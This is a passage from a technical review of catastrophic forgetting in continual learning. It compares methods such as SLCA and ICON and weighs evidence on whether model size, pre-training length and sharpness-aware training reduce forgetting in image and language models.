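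SLCA's stored statistics, unlike HiDe-Prompt's, become slightly out of date as the backbone changes. This may explain some of the gap to joint training that remains after realignment. SLCA also works less well with self-supervised pre-training, finishing 3.8 points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 below on cars. Zhang and colleagues found that some self-supervised models have to change their features more than others to learn the tasks, and they suspect this causes more forgetting. A later version, *SLCA++* (2024), can train a few added parameters instead of the whole backbone, and also comes close to joint training on the less fine-grained datasets.

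These results support the view that pre-trained weights resist forgetting, but only for the features and only at a low learning rate. Even at that rate, elastic weight consolidation added almost nothing (89.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.9% without it), and it also failed in the class-incremental tests by van de Ven and colleagues. It is also unclear whether the backbone needs to keep learning, since RanPAC adapts it only once and scored higher than SLCA on both cars and ImageNet-R. SLCA's results with a frozen backbone make freezing look worse than it is, because McDonnell and colleagues' ridge regression on frozen features scored 11 points higher on CIFAR-100.

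Zhang and colleagues did not train a network from random weights, so their experiments don't measure what pre-training contributes. The closest matched comparison is Lee and colleagues' test with replay. In that test, pre-training greatly raised final accuracy, but accuracy fell by about the same number of points with or without it.

SLCA also works well when only the domains change. In Oh and colleagues' tests, it scored 90.1% on OfficeHome, higher than every method with a frozen backbone. It scored 68.0% on DomainNet and 89.4% on CDDB-Hard, slightly below Lamarck on both. SLCA trains one backbone for all the domains and never explicitly identifies the domain. But the version they tested has a separate set of class outputs for each domain and picks the highest score across all the sets, so the head can still identify the domain implicitly.

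### Sequences in which both classes and domains change

A real system may encounter new classes and new domains in no fixed order. A self-driving car, for example, might have to recognise a new kind of vehicle one month and drive in a new climate the next. Park and colleagues tested this by letting each task bring new classes, a new domain or both. The table gives the final accuracy (%) of a pre-trained transformer on CORe50.

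| What changes | S-Prompts | LAE | ICON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 68.3 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| Domains | 86.5 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| Classes, domains or both | 52.9 | 77.1 | 83.2 |

S-Prompts, which picks a separate prompt for each task, was the best of the existing methods when only the domains changed, but it scored 34 points lower on the mixed sequence. Each of its heads covers only the classes in its own task, so identifying the right domain is no longer enough. LAE, which doesn't depend on identifying the task, performed much better. The mixed sequence also had 40 tasks instead of five or eight, which may have contributed to the drop.

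ICON, Park and colleagues' method, trains adapters on the frozen transformer and makes two changes for mixed sequences. First, it groups past tasks by the direction in which they moved the adapters' weights, and discourages each new task from moving the weights in the directions of dissimilar tasks. Second, it gives a class an extra output when the model recognises that class poorly in a new domain, so that learning to recognise a sketched dog doesn't overwrite the output for photographed dogs. On a mixed sequence of digits in four styles, accuracy was 59.3% with neither change, 68.3% with only the first, 67.0% with only the second and 75.1% with both.

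Changing the classes and the domain together in every task can be easier than changing them separately. On DomainNet, CODA-Prompt scored 67.6% when every task had new classes in a new style and 65.2% when only the classes changed. It scored 49.5% on the mixed sequence, which was again longer, with 30 tasks instead of five. When the classes and style change together, each class appears in only one style, so an image's style narrows down which classes it could belong to.

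The table below summarises the evidence for each setting.

| Setting | What pre-training removes | What remains | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | About two thirds of forgetting when tasks come from one dataset | Larger losses across very different datasets; details the features miss | Strong, with direct comparisons against random weights |
| Domain-incremental | Much of the difficulty of telling domains apart | Losses of 20 points or more on DomainNet when domains share unprotected prompts | Good on what remains; weak on what pre-training removes |
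| Class-incremental | Much of the need to change the backbone, so a low learning rate is enough | Bias in the head; confusion between classes from different tasks | Strong for higher final accuracy; mixed for less forgetting |
| Mixed | Not yet measured against random weights | Failure of methods designed for only one kind of change | Weak, and mostly from one study |

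## Whether larger models and more pre-training reduce forgetting further

Ramasesh and colleagues found that pre-trained image classifiers forgot less when they were larger and had more pre-training, as expected if pre-training protects earlier tasks, but results from language models differ.

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that larger models forgot more. They used LoRA to fine-tune four sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 on only 1,000 examples of one task, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. They did this separately for five tasks and measured the average drop on six general benchmarks. The last column shows the drop when they also penalised the model for diverging from the original model's answers.

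| Parameters | Score before | Drop (points) | Share of score lost | Drop with penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model scored 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's original score.

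### Differences in measurement and learning rate

The larger models started with higher scores and lost a larger share of them, so their bigger drops don't just reflect having more to lose. Allowing for guessing doesn't change this pattern. If guessing alone scored 20 points, the smallest model would have lost 33% of its score above chance and the largest 43%.

What the test covers matters more. Ramasesh and colleagues' main results concern earlier tasks in a sequence, while most language-model studies measure general ability from pre-training. Measurements of general ability also vary with the test. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that most of the drop in general ability comes from tests that require the model to write an answer, such as code or mathematics. A model that has just learned to write headlines might answer too briefly even if it still has the knowledge. Studies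 that measure the model's loss on ordinary text would probably show less of this effect.

The learning rate may also explain part of the conflict. Riemer and colleagues chose it in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the largest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model could forget catastrophically, but that suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. In Riemer and colleagues' tests, the penalty removed most of the forgetting, and what remained no longer rose steadily with size, although the average gain on the new tasks fell from 2.5 to 1.8 points. Their results are therefore good evidence that greater size does not guarantee protection, but they only weakly support the claim that size itself causes forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026), which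 tests a wider range of abilities, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, though smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations.

### Scaling laws for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found a much more regular pattern. They pre-trained five language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then trained them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 12 other kinds of text. They stopped each run when the loss on held-out text of the new kind was lowest, and measured how far the pre-training loss had risen. Across 1,500 runs, the results closely fitted

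L_after = L_before + A D^β / [(1 + Bp)N]^α + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pre-training text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each kind of text.

For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has a middle term 5.5 times smaller, while ten times as many fine-tuning tokens double it. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula gives these rises in pre-training loss, in nats per token:

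| Parameters | No pre-training text | 1% pre-training text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For scientific papers, where B is 544, mixing in 1% of pre-training text lowers the middle term as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. For Wikipedia, it is equivalent to making the model about 4 times larger, and for mathematics problems, which differ more from the pre-training text, 92 times. The mixing had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new text. In this example, the small model's loss still rises noticeably with 1% mixed in, although Bethune and colleagues say that this amount prevents forgetting.

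The constant E is about 0.05 or 0.06 nats for every kind of text, and it does not shrink as models get larger. It probably comes from the learning rate. Pre-training ends with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate.

The smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pre-training. Larger models lost a smaller share, but each bit of progress had taken far more computing time, so forgetting wasted more GPU-hours. Whether larger models did better in this experiment therefore depends on whether forgetting is measured as lost performance or wasted computation.

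The law also predicted the two largest models' pre-training loss from smaller ones, with an average error of 0.83% of the whole loss. But if the loss were 3 nats, that error would be 0.025 nats, nearly a quarter of the 0.11 rise in the table.

The law also does not isolate the effect of model size. Every model had about 100 pre-training tokens per parameter, so the largest was pre-trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. The two largest models were also fine-tuned at less than a third of the others' learning rate, which could have reduced forgetting.

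### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found the same trend in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Training on 40 million tokens of Korean text raised the loss on English and code by 1.45 nats in a model with 160 million parameters and by 0.10 nats in the largest. They argue that the large models forgot little because they had received so little new data for their size, and that they would forget more with longer training.

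Longer training increased forgetting. In separate runs, going from 40 million to 160 million tokens raised it from 0.238 to 0.305 nats (28%) in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats (73%) in the largest model. Both increases are within the 15% to 95% that Bethune and colleagues' exponents imply for four times the data. But the largest model's forgetting was still small, so these runs don't show that the advantage of size would disappear.

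Some of the forgetting also has little to do with a shortage of capacity. Korean text rarely contains English words, so training keeps pushing their scores down a little at every step. Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, turns even tiny pushes into large steps if they always point the same way. For a steady gradient g, the step is roughly

η g / (|g| + ε),

where ε is normally 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ then produces a step of 0.83η, nearly as large as the step from a much stronger gradient. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ shrinks it to 0.0005η. When Han and colleagues made this change in the output layer only, forgetting fell by 39% to 68% in seven models, usually without reducing what they learned. In the largest model it fell from 0.101 to 0.035 nats.

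### Size without pre-training

Marek and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model size from that of pre-training quality. They pre-trained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on new text. The larger models forgot less, which the researchers attribute to spare capacity, since a language model can store only about two to four bits per parameter. But a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of greater size from that of shorter pre-training. Most of the models had fewer than 50 million parameters, and replay reduced forgetting much more than size did.

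Spare capacity may also help during pre-training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that a large model retains part of what it learns from a rare task until the task appears again, while in a small model, updates from common tasks undo that learning before then.

Experiments that start from random weights show that extra width alone is not enough to reduce forgetting. One group had found that wider networks forget less, while another had found that the advantage vanishes with longer training. To explain the difference, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 in stages, using two ways of scaling the network. Width reduced forgetting only with the scaling that makes a wider network's features change less during training, which researchers call "lazy" learning. It did not help with the other scaling,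 under which the features change by a similar amount at every width.

A simple example shows why width can make learning lazy. Suppose a network multiplies each of N features, all equal to 1, by its own weight, then adds the results and divides the sum by √N. Raising the output by 1 requires each weight to change by 1/√N, which is 0.1 with 100 features but only 0.01 with 10,000. A wide network can therefore learn the new task while each weight barely moves.

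Graldi and colleagues measured forgetting as a share of each task's original accuracy, because wider networks often learn more and so have more accuracy to lose. The best final accuracy came from an intermediate amount of feature learning, which was about the same at every width. Less feature learning hurt performance on new tasks, while more of it caused much more forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that width helps when learning is lazy and training stops early. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) finds that the benefit shrinks as networks get wider.

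Good pre-training could make learning lazy in much the same way, because features that are already useful need little change. That might explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found that increasing size reduced forgetting in pre-trained networks but not in networks trained from scratch.

### Sequential pre-training and later learning

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied the related problem of whether early training makes later data harder to learn. They trained small image classifiers on correctly or randomly labelled images for 30,000 updates, then trained both groups for another 120,000 updates, three quarters of them on correct labels. Starting with random labels reduced the final accuracy of narrow networks, but this effect shrank sharply as width increased. Wider networks also reused fewer of the hidden units that had been most active in the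 first stage.

This is evidence that larger size can protect plasticity, but not that it reduces forgetting, because networks of every size ended with low accuracy on the random labels they had learned first.

The language-model experiments do not clearly show a benefit from size. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then on data that was 75% English for the second half. At all three sizes, the models that started with something other than English had a higher final loss on English than those that started with English.

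The researchers suggest that even the largest model lacked capacity because they increased the training data with model size. But the data grew more slowly than the models, so the smallest model saw about 2.9 bytes of text per parameter and the largest only 1.4. English also made up 87.5% of training for the models that began with it but only 37.5% for the others, whose higher loss could simply reflect less training on English.

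Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, replaces 30% of updates throughout training with examples from the later data. It lowered the English loss but also raised the share of English to about 56%. In a further test more relevant to forgetting, the smallest models trained first on English and then only on the other material. Exposure Therapy lowered the combined loss for all four kinds of data, even though the models saw less English than before. Harwani and Zheng suggest that early exposure helped the models retain English.

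### When longer pre-training makes a model fragile

More pre-training can also make a model easier to damage through fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, more text always improved the model. After instruction tuning, however, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on general benchmarks than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

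This decline did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The smaller model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, so the ratio of training tokens to parameters may matter more than the total number of tokens.

The versions of OLMo-1B came from one training run and had different learning rates when saved, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained small models separately for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. The longer they pre-trained a model, the more its pre-training loss rose when they added random noise to its weights or fine-tuned it at a fixed learning rate. When they instead chose the best learning rate for each new task, pre-training for long enough still raised the pre-training loss after fine-tuning on four of six datasets.

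They explain the fragility with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pre-training loss by σ². But it also gives noise another way to do damage. If the layers have width d and the noise in each weight has standard deviation γ, the net change in the loss is

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss by (2 − σ)σ. A feature of strength 3 therefore lowers the loss by 3, but one of strength 1 raises it by 1. During long pre-training, the model eventually learns features so weak that they add more fragility than accuracy.

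They also prove that overtraining is "inevitable" when fine-tuning has no penalty for changing the model, but only if the new task differs enough from pre-training. In an idealised case, fine-tuning changes a learned feature's strength from σ_old to σ_new, which adds (σ_new − σ_old)² to the pre-training loss. Never learning the feature would have added σ_old², so learning it leaves the pre-training loss higher only if σ_new is more than twice σ_old. They also assume that a feature missing after pre-training stays missing during fine-tuning, so a less pre-trained network keeps a lower pre-training loss partly because it fails to learn the new task.

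### Sharpness-aware pre-training

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced this fragility by pre-training with SAM, the method that Mehta and colleagues had used during fine-tuning. Each update has two steps:

ε = ρ g/‖g‖, then θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε).

The first step moves a distance ρ along the gradient g, and the second applies the gradient found there to the original weights θ.

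Suppose one minimum has a loss of 2.00 and a curvature of 10, and another has a loss of 2.02 and a curvature of 2. Ordinary training favours the first. Within a distance ρ of 0.1, the highest losses are 2.05 and 2.03, so SAM favours the second. If fine-tuning later moves the weights by 0.3 in the curved direction, the first loss rises to 2.45 but the second only to 2.11.

Watts and colleagues found the same trade-off when they pre-trained models with 20 million to 150 million parameters and compared forgetting at the same loss on the new data. When a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on computer code, its pre-training loss rose by 0.1 if it had been pre-trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and by 0.5 if it had been pre-trained the ordinary way. SAM's advantage generally grew with longer pre-training. It remained when the models had the same pre-training loss before fine-tuning,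 so slower learning cannot explain it.

Raising the peak learning rate in pre-training and shortening the final period in which the rate is lowered also reduced forgetting, even when these changes made the original model worse. Marek and colleagues likewise found less forgetting after pre-training at a high learning rate.

SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for training because each update needs two gradients, but using it only for the last tenth of pre-training kept much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues also used SAM to train a billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens after it had already been trained on 4 trillion. This reduced the drop in general benchmark scores by 22% to 35% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset, but not after fine-tuning on music text.

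These results strengthen the case that flat minima reduce forgetting. Mehta and colleagues had searched for sharpness in a small random set of directions, while Watts and colleagues measured curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. SAM lowered this curvature and longer pre-training raised it, so pre-training does not simply make a model flatter. Mehta and colleagues' finding of flatter minima and this result can both be right, because Mehta and colleagues measured the loss on the later tasks and Watts and colleagues measured the pre-training loss.

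Curvature explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Estimates based on it usually exceeded the actual rise in loss, especially after long ordinary pre-training or fine-tuning at a high learning rate. SAM models also held up better when the researchers added random noise or stored the weights with less precision, so their robustness evidently extends beyond learning new tasks.

### Supervised and self-supervised pre-training

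These language models all had self-supervised pre-training, so we cannot tell from them whether supervised pre-training would have reduced forgetting more. The image results are mixed. Among Petit and colleagues' starting models, the self-supervised DINOv2 forgot least, but SLCA and simple prompt methods did worse with self-supervised features than with supervised ones. This may be partly because some self-supervised networks are harder to adapt to a sequence of tasks.

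Continuing self-supervised training on new data can cause very little forgetting, but only if the new data are similar enough to the earlier training data. Han and colleagues trained three models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters to predict the next token in new text. Training on mathematics raised the loss on other text by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats, while training on Korean raised it by 0.51 to 0.66 nats. The training objective was the same in both cases, so self-supervision alone does not explain why mathematics caused so little forgetting.

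For two Pythia models, the risk of forgetting could be ranked before training by counting how often the next token in the old text was one that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. This share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in that order. The count did not reliably predict how much different models would forget.

### An experiment that would settle the question of scale

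To separate the effects of model size and pre-training length, researchers would need to vary them independently. They could train each of three model sizes on 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, using the same data and finishing each run with the same learning-rate schedule. If size helps only by leaving spare capacity, models trained on the same number of tokens per parameter should forget about equally when they learn new material in proportion to their size. If larger models still forget less, size must help in some other way.

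Each model would then learn the same sequence of tasks at several learning rates. Comparing models that perform equally well on each new task would keep a badly chosen rate, or a failure to learn, from being mistaken for an effect of size. Training the same networks from random starting weights would show how much of the benefit comes from pre-training.

The tests should measure forgetting of earlier tasks and of pre-trained knowledge separately, and report both the absolute drop and the share lost. They should also cover new tasks, new domains and new classes. The scaling laws for language models measure only the loss of pre-trained knowledge, so they cannot show whether a larger model is better at telling apart classes learned at different times.
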